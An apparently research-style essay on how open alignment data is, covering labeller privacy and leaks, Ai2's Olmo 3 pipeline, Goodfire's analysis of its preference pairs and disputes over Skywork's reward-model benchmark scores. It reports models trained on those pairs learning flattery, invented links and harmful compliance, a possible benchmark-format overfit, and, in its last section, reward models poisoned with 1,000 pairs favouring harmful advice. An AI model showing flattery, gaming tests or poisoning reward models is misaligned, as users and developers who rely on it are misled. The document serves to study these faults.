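The setting that allows this use is on by default for OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education accounts. Opting out does not cover earlier conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, but only for users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models. An opt-in rule gives users more control, but people who opt in may ask for different things from those who don't. OpenAI's default produces a broader sample of consumers but leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT through their employers.

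Other developers have faced similar complaints. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors for Meta had seen private information that users shared with its chatbots. Meta replied that it intentionally limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information under its published policies. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations.

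### The privacy argument and its limits

When *The New York Times* demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations for its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company objected on privacy grounds, saying that they were highly personal and came from people with no connection to the case. The privacy objection to publishing such conversations is even stronger, because a court can restrict who reads the evidence, but nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

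Removing names and addresses reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI uses a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details, and has released another version with open weights. On a corrected public benchmark, the released filter found 98.08% of the details it should have masked. If a million conversations each contained one such detail and the filter did equally well on them, it would miss about 19,000. Its performance also depends on the kind of text. On one test of adaptation to a specialised field, its F1 score, which reflects both missed details and false alarms, rose from 54% to 96% after extra training.

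The filter looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It does not cover medical diagnoses or accounts of family quarrels, though a relative might recognise the person from either. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss unusual identifiers, especially in short texts.

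Consent is another obstacle. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that their conversations are used to train ChatGPT unless they opt out. Users who accept this have not agreed to the publication of their conversations. European law may also require more than the removal of names. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them. A developer that wanted to publish old conversations would have to consider what it told users when it collected them.

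Alignment data can also contain other companies' secrets. Storyboard18, a business news site, describes reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload actual files from previous jobs. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal material first, using a special tool. Legal experts warned that this relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential. If a contractor misses something, publishing the files would expose a former employer's secrets.

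These are good reasons to keep real conversations and workplace files private, but much of the other material presents little or no privacy risk.

| Material | Personal information in it | Main precaution before release |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | None, unless they quote real conversations | Replace real examples with invented ones |
| Aggregate statistics | None, if each figure covers many people | Leave out very small groups |
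| Comparisons on prompts written by labellers | Usually little | Remove details about the labellers |
| Reward model trained on real conversations | Possibly some traces | Test whether anyone can recover them |
| Real conversations with ratings | Often a great deal | Obtain consent and check the text closely |

OpenAI published the labelling instructions for InstructGPT separately from the prompts, many of which came from customers. It could do the same for Project Lily and give the date of each rule change. It could also report how often contractors agreed with each other, what share of replies they marked down for flattery and whether they rated longer replies higher. Users could then compare OpenAI's stated policy with ChatGPT's behaviour without reading anyone's conversation. They would still have to trust OpenAI's figures, because checking them requires access to the ratings. A developer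 may have commercial reasons to keep its instructions secret, but it needs to justify those separately from privacy.

### Leaks from Scale AI and Mercor

In June 2025, *Business Insider* found that Scale AI had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. These contained internal instructions, training data and project materials, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google.

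The leak exposed documents that three competing AI developers had expected Scale AI to protect. Outsiders with the link could also have edited some of the files. A changed instruction could have affected thousands of judgements before anyone noticed, and the developer would have trained on the results. Publishing a read-only copy would not have created this risk, because readers could not have altered the version that labellers used.

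Mercor, which processes payments for Project Lily's contractors, has had a data breach unrelated to the project. International Business Times reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after the breach. Vendors hold material from several developers as well as records about their own workers, so one breach can harm many parties.

The public learned from Project Lily's documents which habits OpenAI wanted to discourage in ChatGPT. But a leak is a poor substitute for publication, because readers see only what a source could obtain and a reporter chose to describe, and OpenAI may since have changed the rules. The leak also exposed real users' prompts to journalists, which OpenAI could have avoided by publishing the instructions itself. Contractors who pass on such documents also risk losing the work, because OpenAI requires its service providers to keep user content confidential.

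### Why labellers' identity and working conditions matter

Lambert points out that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models. This raises questions about who these workers are and how their workplace influences their judgements. One reason to ask is that the judgements of NVIDIA's two contractors differed. Outsiders can study this difference because NVIDIA named the contractors.

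Much less is public about the contractors on Project Lily. The recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles finds some of them. One contractor in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour, which The Insider describes as noticeably above average for similar content moderation work, but one person's pay is weak evidence of what the whole workforce earns. At $50 an hour, 200 people working full time would cost $400,000 a week in wages alone, so a project with hundreds of contractors could quickly exceed Lambert's example of a smaller contract.

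Pay and deadlines could affect a reward model by changing how carefully labellers read. Lambert describes prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on which answer people choose. Labellers who earn a fixed amount per task have a reason to hurry, and may then judge an answer by its opening or layout. This effect is plausible but unmeasured. To test it, researchers would need to know how vendors pay labellers and how long each judgement takes. These facts also bear on how workers are treated, and some transparency scores include questions for developers about pay and working conditions.

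Changes in the instructions can have a similar effect. The Project Lily contractor complained that the guidelines often changed and sometimes contradicted each other. Suppose a developer first tells labellers to favour short answers, and they choose the shorter one 90% of the time. It then reverses the rule, and they choose the shorter one only 10% of the time. If 70% of the comparisons come from the first period, labellers will have chosen the shorter answer in 66% of all cases:

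0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on all the comparisons would score the shorter answer higher by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. If it were trained only on comparisons made under the first rule, the gap would be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. Labellers who had always mildly preferred short answers could have produced the same 66%, so someone with only the reward model, or with undated comparisons, couldn't tell whether the policy had been reversed. The dates of the comparisons and of each version of the instructions would be enough to settle this.

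## Ai2's Olmo 3 and what it takes to reproduce alignment training

Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI have each published some parts of an alignment pipeline and withheld others. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, publishes the whole pipeline. Its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, come with their training data, code, logs and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each training stage.

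Reproducing such a model can mean rerunning the recipe to see whether it gives the same result, changing one part to measure its effect, or applying the recipe to a different model. These tasks require different materials and cost from a few thousand dollars to several million.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Ai2's earlier recipe, Tülu 3 (November 2024), consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. For the preference data, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4o judged the answers. Ai2 applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is secret, so outsiders could study the post-training but not what the model had learned before it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 then applied the recipe to its own base models, whose pretraining data is public.

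Olmo 3 keeps the three training stages. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), covers models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters in two main versions: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | What supplies the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.3 million examples | About 2.2 million examples | Answers written mostly by other models |
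| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 259,922 pairs | The size of the answering model; for Instruct, also GPT-4.1's judgements |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 171,950 prompts | Automatic checks and an LLM judge |

Ai2 took the prompts for Think's fine-tuning data from public collections and had two open-weight models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, write most of the reasoning and answers. It then removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or wrong answers. It also removed reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", the kind of editorial decision that outsiders rarely learn about for other developers' models.

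Ai2 made Think's preference pairs by giving each prompt to Qwen3 32B and to Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and recording the larger model's answer as chosen without comparing the two. For Instruct, it added pairs judged by GPT-4.1, as well as some longer conversations. The larger model also tends to write longer answers, so a model trained on these pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in Instruct's chat data.

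Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses a different kind of reward for each kind of prompt. Automatic checks score mathematics, code and whether responses follow precise instructions such as a word limit. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of Think's prompts, Qwen3 32B scores responses between 0 and 1. The balance between these rewards therefore depends largely on the number of prompts of each kind, and Ai2 publishes those numbers.

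Ai2 trained no reward model for Olmo 3, but the technical report includes the judge's prompts and anyone can download the judge, so outsiders can score answers the same way Ai2 did. In this stage, Ai2 also dropped the β penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty limits how far a small bias in the reward can push the assistant, although Ettinger and colleagues report no over-optimisation as a result of removing it.

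### What the checkpoints reveal

The released checkpoints let outsiders see which training stage produced a change. Ettinger and colleagues report the scores below, among others, for Think 32B. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, which Ai2 made by continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
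| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, graded by a language model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the score by more than nine points, and reinforcement learning then erased the entire gain. A user with only the final weights would see a score of 69.1 and might conclude that post-training after the first stage had not improved chat. A researcher with the checkpoints can look for when in training the answers got worse and examine the rewards used there.

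The checkpoints also let readers investigate errors in the report itself. One table gives the DPO version of Think 32B a score of 80.6 on IFEval, another test of following instructions, and a second table gives it 82.3. Readers could not resolve a similar discrepancy in the data counts in Meta's Llama 2 paper, but here anyone can download the checkpoint and run the test with Ai2's evaluation code.

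Researchers can often study training by using the checkpoints, without training anything themselves. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how post-training changes the way models use what they represent internally, using six base models from four developers. It could follow the change stage by stage in three of them, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the fully open Apertus, because their developers had released the intermediate checkpoints.

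### Rerunning the recipe

Ai2 has itself rerun one of the expensive stages, the reinforcement learning for Think 7B. The first run took about 15 days, and the second, after the team improved its software, took 6 days and reached similar performance. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on one lucky run, but the team had designed the training and could draw on knowledge that is not in the paper.

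An outsider who repeats Ai2's training should expect a similar but not identical model. In Ai2's system, some machines generate answers while others update the model, and the updates arrive in the middle of an answer, so small differences in timing change what the model learns from. Anyone can train on exactly the same DPO pairs, but in reinforcement learning only the prompts are fixed, and the model has to produce new answers.

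Some of Ai2's choices are hard to repeat from the released files. The team selected checkpoints partly through what it calls "vibe tests", in which staff questioned the model and judged its answers informally. Ai2 chose the version of Instruct trained with the length limit because these tests almost always favoured it, although it scored lower in mathematics. The tests left no comparisons for others to examine.

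### Changing one ingredient

Ai2 based its choice of preference pairs on an experiment that outsiders can repeat. Ettinger and colleagues started from a development version of Think 7B that had completed fine-tuning and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. They trained one copy to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers, and its average fell to 64.5. They trained another with DPO to prefer the same answers over those of Qwen3 0.6B, and its average rose to 72.9.

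Training the model to copy the good answers therefore hurt it, but pairing the same answers with weaker ones for DPO helped. This is possible because the DPO loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The model can learn what makes one answer stronger than another even if its own answers are already about as good as the stronger one. DPO brought large improvements in mathematics but lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points.

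An outsider can run this test with the released fine-tuned checkpoint instead of the development version. In Ai2's own evaluation, DPO raised that checkpoint's average from 70.1 to 72.7, the same 2.6-point gain. Adding 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average to 74.1, compared with 71.9 for reinforcement learning without DPO.

A second experiment explains why Ai2 used such a weak model for the rejected answers. When the team updated the OLMo 2 method with better answering models and a better judge, Instruct 7B's average score did not improve (55.4, versus 55.5 with the old data). Ettinger and colleagues suspect that all the answers had become too good, which left little contrast within a pair. When they included weak models in the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the ones based on model size gave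 60.4.

### Faults that outsiders found in the preference data

Choosing answers by the size of the model that wrote them takes little effort, but it means that nobody judges whether each preference is a good one. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inner workings of models, has studied the consequences. Its method, described in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), runs the chosen and rejected answers through a model before training, breaks the model's internal activity into features that correspond to recognisable concepts, and tests which concepts are more common in the chosen answers. Training is likely to strengthen those concepts.

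Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work, reports that these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. Goodfire has a reason to present the method favourably, since it sells a product based on it. But the preference pairs are public, and Goodfire has put a browsable version online, so others can check its examples.

The most serious finding is that DPO on Ai2's pairs made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially when the request was framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the chosen answer played along with the fiction and the rejected answer refused. Ai2's overall safety score only weakly reflects this problem. During DPO, it fell from 92.1 to 88.9 for Instruct 32B but rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9, for Instruct 7B.

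Other faults were narrower. Models learned to give more web links on sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented. They also learned to praise users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless questions about physics, although flattery in general did not increase. One group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, over answers that politely declined to write it. Ai2's method may have caused this, since it automatically ranks a small model's refusal below a large model's compliance.

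Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways to prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait. A developer can remove the relevant data, lower the reward when the trait appears, or strengthen the trait inside the model during training so that the model doesn't need to learn it. The developer can also prompt for the trait during training and drop the prompt afterwards, so that the model connects the trait with the prompt. To check these methods, the team planted traits, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the data. All four methods reduced the planted traits substantially, though removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality. On the real data, Goodfire could prevent the loss of safety while keeping most of the gain in performance, but it only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics.

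Researchers have also retrained OLMo 2 to confirm that particular preference pairs cause particular behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, traced a form of harmful compliance to individual pairs and checked the link by retraining on modified data. In a similar test on OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire removed the pairs its detector had flagged, and the harmful behaviour fell by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many had been labelled the wrong way round.

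Such experiments need the preference pairs, the pre-DPO checkpoint and the training settings. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Ai2 (2026) that his team could change one component and measure the effect against the official checkpoints.

### Carrying the recipe to another model

Goodfire also trained Meta's Llama models on Ai2's preference data, using the Olmo 3 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and the older Tülu 3 pairs for the 70-billion-parameter one. General performance rose and resistance to some harmful requests fell, as it had with Olmo. The problem therefore comes at least partly from the data, and any developer who reuses the data may run into it.

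DPO pairs are easy to reuse because the answers are already written, and many of the answers in the Olmo 3 pairs came from Qwen models rather than Olmo. Reinforcement learning data is harder to reuse. Before training Think 7B, Ai2 had the model attempt each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than five times, since it had little left to learn from them. Another model would solve different prompts easily, so its developer should repeat the filtering. Even without new filtering, the other model must generate all the answers again.

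Skipping the filtering may not matter much for a closely related model. Ettinger and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version of Think 7B learned about equally well from prompts filtered with its own attempts and from prompts filtered with the DPO version's attempts. For the 32B model, they reused the 7B model's prompts to save time and computing power, and compensated by skipping, during training, any prompt on which all the model's answers received the same reward. This doesn't show that the same prompts would suit a much stronger model, which might solve nearly all of them.

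### Open-R1 and the limits of weights alone

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on the method, but not the training data or code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, soon began a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts. It had to write its own training code and gather problems. To obtain worked solutions, it had R1 solve the problems and kept the answers that passed checks.

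Open-R1 came closest to a reproduction with the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples to imitate R1. Hugging Face published about 350,000 examples of its own and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's version on several reasoning benchmarks. Open-R1 did not reproduce R1 itself. Solutions written by R1 show what its training achieved but don't contain the rewards used in that training. DeepSeek had also used reward models to make R1 helpful and harmless, and Open-R1 had no way to recover those reward models or the preference data behind them.

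Secret pretraining data also causes a problem for anyone who tries to repeat R1's reinforcement learning on another open-weight model. If that model saw the test questions in pretraining, its scores may rise because reinforcement learning brings back memorised answers. In earlier work on such models, even random rewards improved the scores. Ettinger and colleagues rewarded answers from Olmo 3's base model at random, and none of the benchmark scores improved. They could also compare the test questions directly with the pretraining data, which outsiders cannot do for R1.

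### Computing costs and other limits

Ai2 took about 56 days to train Think 32B from scratch on 1,024 H100 GPUs. It estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. The table applies the same hourly price to individual stages.

| Run | Processors and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for Think 32B, one setting | 64 for up to 18 hours | $2,300 |
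| Reinforcement learning for Think 7B, one pass through the data | 40 for 7 days | $13,000 |
| Fine-tuning for Think 32B, four settings | 1,024 for 36 hours | $74,000 |
| Extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 224 for 21 days | $226,000 |

Goodfire and others have concentrated on DPO, probably in part because it costs little. A university group could afford to repeat it with several versions of the data, but very few could afford to repeat the 21-day run even once, and a controlled comparison needs at least two runs. These figures also leave out failed experiments, staff and much of the testing. Testing took 10 to 20% of Ai2's computing budget while it developed the recipe on its 7B model.

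Ai2 has since released smaller models for researchers with less computing power. *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with intermediate checkpoints and training code. Because they are base models, they help researchers study pretraining but add no alignment data.

Olmo 3 is also weaker than the best models. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B beats Qwen3 32B on AIME 2025 (78.1 to 70.9), but trails it in programming (83.3 to 90.2 on LiveCodeBench) and on logic puzzles (80.1 to 88.3 on ZebraLogic). Qwen3 32B is an open model from 2025, and the leading proprietary models are considerably stronger. A fault in Olmo 3's data is a good reason to look for the same fault elsewhere, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's or Anthropic's data contains it.

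Olmo 3's pipeline is fully open, but much of its alignment data came from Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, whose training data is private. The proprietary models' licences also limit how others may use their output. If Olmo 3 has learned a behaviour from Qwen3 32B, researchers can find the answers it learned from, but they can't trace why Qwen3 produced those answers.

The largest gap in Olmo 3's data is human judgement. People wrote many of the prompts, but the preferences came from AI models. Either a larger model's response was treated as better than a smaller model's, or a model judged which response was better. Olmo 3 therefore lets outsiders reproduce a modern form of preference training without learning much about what people prefer. Lambert estimates that one of the smaller vendor contracts for human comparisons would cost $500,000, more than twice the cost of the 21-day run.

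## Skywork's open reward models and the public benchmarks

Ai2 trained no reward model for Olmo 3, but its researchers run the best-known public tests of other developers' reward models. Several of the top scores have come from Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. Skywork publishes the weights of its reward models, so anyone can use them to train an assistant. It also published the training data for its first series, released in 2024, but not for its much stronger second series, released in 2025. Researchers have disagreed about how far to trust the second series' scores.

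### How a benchmark tests a reward model

Each prompt in a reward model benchmark comes with a better and a worse answer. The reward model scores both, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the first widely used test of this kind in *RewardBench*. It has 2,985 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, including pairs of working and faulty programs. Reward models soon scored above 90%, and the higher scores became less informative. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results in RLHF. Skywork's own researchers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that models that improved from about 80 to over 90 on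 RewardBench did not reliably improve on newer tests.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old test with 1,865 harder prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot. The team also checked the prompts against 20 common benchmarks for assistants and found no overlap. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The last column below shows the scores of the paper's top model overall, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

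| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids false claims | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that an assistant should not fulfil | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | 98.4 |
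| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The format probably accounts for part of the drop. If a reward model scores the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will score the right answer highest of four only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The ties domain also tests the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, but a small gap between their scores, like the one in the earlier example about answer length, could train an assistant to say "red" almost every time. The benchmark therefore gives credit when the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

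### Whether accuracy predicts a better assistant

Developers can use a reward model without any training by generating several answers and keeping the one it scores highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way on seven benchmarks for assistants, with 16 answers to each prompt. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with the results (0.87).

RewardBench 2 scores were a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train the fine-tuned version of Ai2's Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Ai2's DPO version, trained on preference data that the team also used for its reward models, averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the fine-tuned version to about the same level as the DPO version, provided that they suited the model being trained.

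Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the assistant at all. Performance fell most when the reward model and the assistant had started from different models, even if both models came from the same Llama base model. It also fell when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than the assistant. This fits the earlier point about on-policy data. The experiment covered only one small assistant, but the gap remained when the team changed β.

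Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model with the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of simply downloading the top model. Developers can do this only if the recipe and the data are public.

### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

In September 2024 Skywork released 80,000 preference pairs selected from public collections. The reward models it trained on these pairs rose to the top of RewardBench. Zhilin Wang (2025) writes in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that Lambert then showed that some of the data overlapped with the benchmark.

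The overlapping items came from Magpie, whose creators generated prompts by giving an assistant no question and letting it write one. Barbero and colleagues later used a similar method to extract training data from OLMo 2. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained its model on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced, though he could not trace each one. If he was right, Skywork could have picked up test questions unknowingly.

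Skywork removed the pairs that shared a run of more than seven words with RewardBench. By mid-October, it had posted a retrained model linked to the corrected dataset (Skywork, 2024). Liu and colleagues report that the two main models' scores rose slightly after the correction, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. The overlap had apparently contributed little to Skywork's lead, and outsiders could learn this because they had the data and both versions of the models.

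Problems in a popular dataset can also spread to the models trained on it. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data.

### How people and AI curated 40 million pairs

Skywork gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for its second series of reward models. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models, and many of the labels were unreliable. Skywork wanted to find and correct the bad labels without paying people to read every pair.

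The first stage covered up to a million pairs over eight rounds. Language models described each pair, including the kind of task and the qualities a good answer should have. Human annotators then judged a small share of the pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

Skywork trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. For each pair the model got wrong, the pipeline fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. When the model was right, the pipeline fetched fewer depending on the model's confidence, such as four at 60% and one at 90%. A group of language models labelled the new pairs after seeing how people had judged similar ones, and the next round began.

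In the second stage, which involved no people, Skywork kept a pair if a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs agreed with the existing label and either the best reward model so far or the AI judges did too. This left 26 million pairs. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 each, these cost at most about $85,000, far less than the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small vendor contract.

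The experiments suggest that this small human contribution mattered most:

- Adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion.
- In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points. Human filtering raised it by 2.3.
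- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. With the descriptions and outside tools, they added 3.2.
- After eight rounds, filtering with human guidance had reached 79.0, compared with 74.2 without it.

### What Skywork released

Skywork released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It trained seven on the 26 million curated pairs. It trained the eighth, an experimental version called 40M, on those pairs and on discarded pairs whose labels it had reversed. The standard 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and the experimental one averaged 88.6. The previous best open reward model averaged 73.8.

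*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the curation of its dataset in detail, but Wang reported in July 2025 that Skywork had not released the dataset and had no current plans to do so. Readers also asked for it on the paper's Hugging Face page, but nobody from Skywork had replied by May 2026.

The paper gives no clear reason for withholding the data. Liu and colleagues write that the licences of the source collections allow redistribution. Their scan for personal information flagged only 0.07% of the pairs, and most of the items it rated as sensitive were indirect details such as age or fictional usernames. Outsiders can download many of the original pairs elsewhere, but they cannot see which ones Skywork kept, which labels it reversed or what its annotators decided, and these choices produced most of the improvement.

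### Wang's case against tests with open data

Wang, lead author of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, first thought the new scores meant reward modelling might be a solved problem, but then became suspicious. He works on competing data and reward models. In Skywork's own comparison of training datasets, HelpSteer2 did considerably worse than several other public collections.

His figures come from the experimental model. The last column adds the results of the standard version.

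| Benchmark | Previous best, according to Wang | Skywork's experimental model | Skywork's standard 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 86% | 96% | 92.8% |
| RMB | 74% | 89% | 86.4% |
| JudgeBench | 80% | 83% | 80.0% |

Wang found it implausible that one small model could lead on every test when the tests correlate poorly with one another. He was most surprised by the result on JudgeBench, which contains difficult reasoning problems. Skywork's model produces a score in a single step, yet it beat the previous record holder, OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes thousands of words of reasoning before giving a verdict.

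Wang suggested that Skywork might have selected data that suited the benchmarks, or that the training pairs might contain test questions. Nearly all of the test data had been public since October 2024. The starting model might also have seen some of it, since the version built on Llama 3.1 beat the one built on the newer Qwen3. Wang puts this gap at 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but those numbers match the experimental model, which was trained on extra data. Between models trained on the same pairs, the paper's scores give gaps of 10.2 and 6.6 points.

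Without the dataset, Wang had to look for indirect evidence. JudgeBench includes 154 knowledge questions with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is correct. Four Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. The experimental model lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%.

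After the deletion, the experimental model made 21 fewer correct rankings on the 154 questions, a drop of 13.6 points, while the standard 8-billion-parameter model made seven fewer. The experimental model then scored below the standard one, so its advantage on these questions had depended on the format. This is reasonable evidence that it had learned the format of that test, but it does not show that Skywork trained on the questions. Wang calls contamination possible but not certain.

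### Skywork's evidence, and what outsiders cannot check

Skywork had tried to remove test questions by deleting every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. The current version of the paper adds a stricter search, which looks for matches of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and answers and uses a language model to rule out common phrases. Liu and colleagues report that none of the new matches was real contamination.

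Word matching is known to miss some paraphrased questions and some multiple-choice questions whose options have been reordered. Nobody outside Skywork can repeat the search or try a better method, because both require the training pairs.

Other results make it unlikely that contamination explains most of the improvement. The standard model scored highest on RewardBench 2, which Ai2 had built mainly from unseen prompts and published about a month before Skywork's paper. It also agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time on Skywork's internal test, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, though outsiders cannot check that result.

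Wang had objected that Skywork did not use its reward models to train an assistant, but Skywork does so in the current paper. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.0 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 52.3 with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model and to 45.9 with Skywork's earlier model of the same size. The new reward model was built on Llama, so it improved an assistant from another model family, which is unexpected given Ai2's experiments. However, Skywork drew the training prompts from its own preference data, and chat benchmarks measure different skills from the nine tests that Ai2 used.

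### Open training data and private tests

Much of Wang's argument concerns secret training data, although he blames open test data in his title. If a developer publishes the weights and the training data, others can search for overlap with the test data and expose it. A developer who publishes only the weights faces less risk of discovery and may gain more from tuning a model to the test. He compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and honest sellers eventually leave.

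Skywork's two series support this part of his argument. In 2024 Lambert found the overlap, and Skywork corrected it within weeks. The suspicion about the second series rests on one altered test, and Skywork could largely settle it by releasing the pairs. Publishing the training data lets outsiders find contamination and measure its effect, though it does not prevent contamination.

Wang proposes that leaderboards label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed. In the longer term, he suggests keeping some test data private so that developers cannot train on it, as Scale AI does for one of its leaderboards. The organisers can test an open-weight model themselves without showing anyone the questions, but they would have to send the questions to the developer if a reward model is available only through that developer's online service.

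Private tests also have a drawback, because outsiders cannot check them for wrong labels. Wang could not have run his JudgeBench experiment if he had been unable to read the questions. Benchmark developers could publish some questions for inspection and keep a matching set secret. If a model then scored much higher on the public questions, that would suggest it had been tuned to them.

Wang's remaining proposal is to train the same assistant with each reward model and test the resulting versions. This comes closest to measuring what developers want to know, but it is expensive, and Ai2's results suggest that the choice of assistant would affect how the reward models rank.

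### Relying on a downloaded reward model

Many developers download a reward model and use it unchanged, so they adopt any faults it has. Skywork's models, for example, have value biases that none of these benchmarks was designed to find. Someone could also alter a good reward model and upload the result as an improved version.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained two of Skywork's reward models on only 1,000 preference pairs that favoured harmful advice in one field. Before this training, the models preferred the sound advice in every test pair. Afterwards, they preferred the harmful advice in most pairs, including those from fields the training had not covered.

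On RewardBench 2, the standard benchmark, the altered versions of the Llama-based model scored only about five points lower than the original. They still scored higher than Skywork's unaltered Qwen-based model of the same size, so a developer choosing between them by overall score would have picked a dangerous model.

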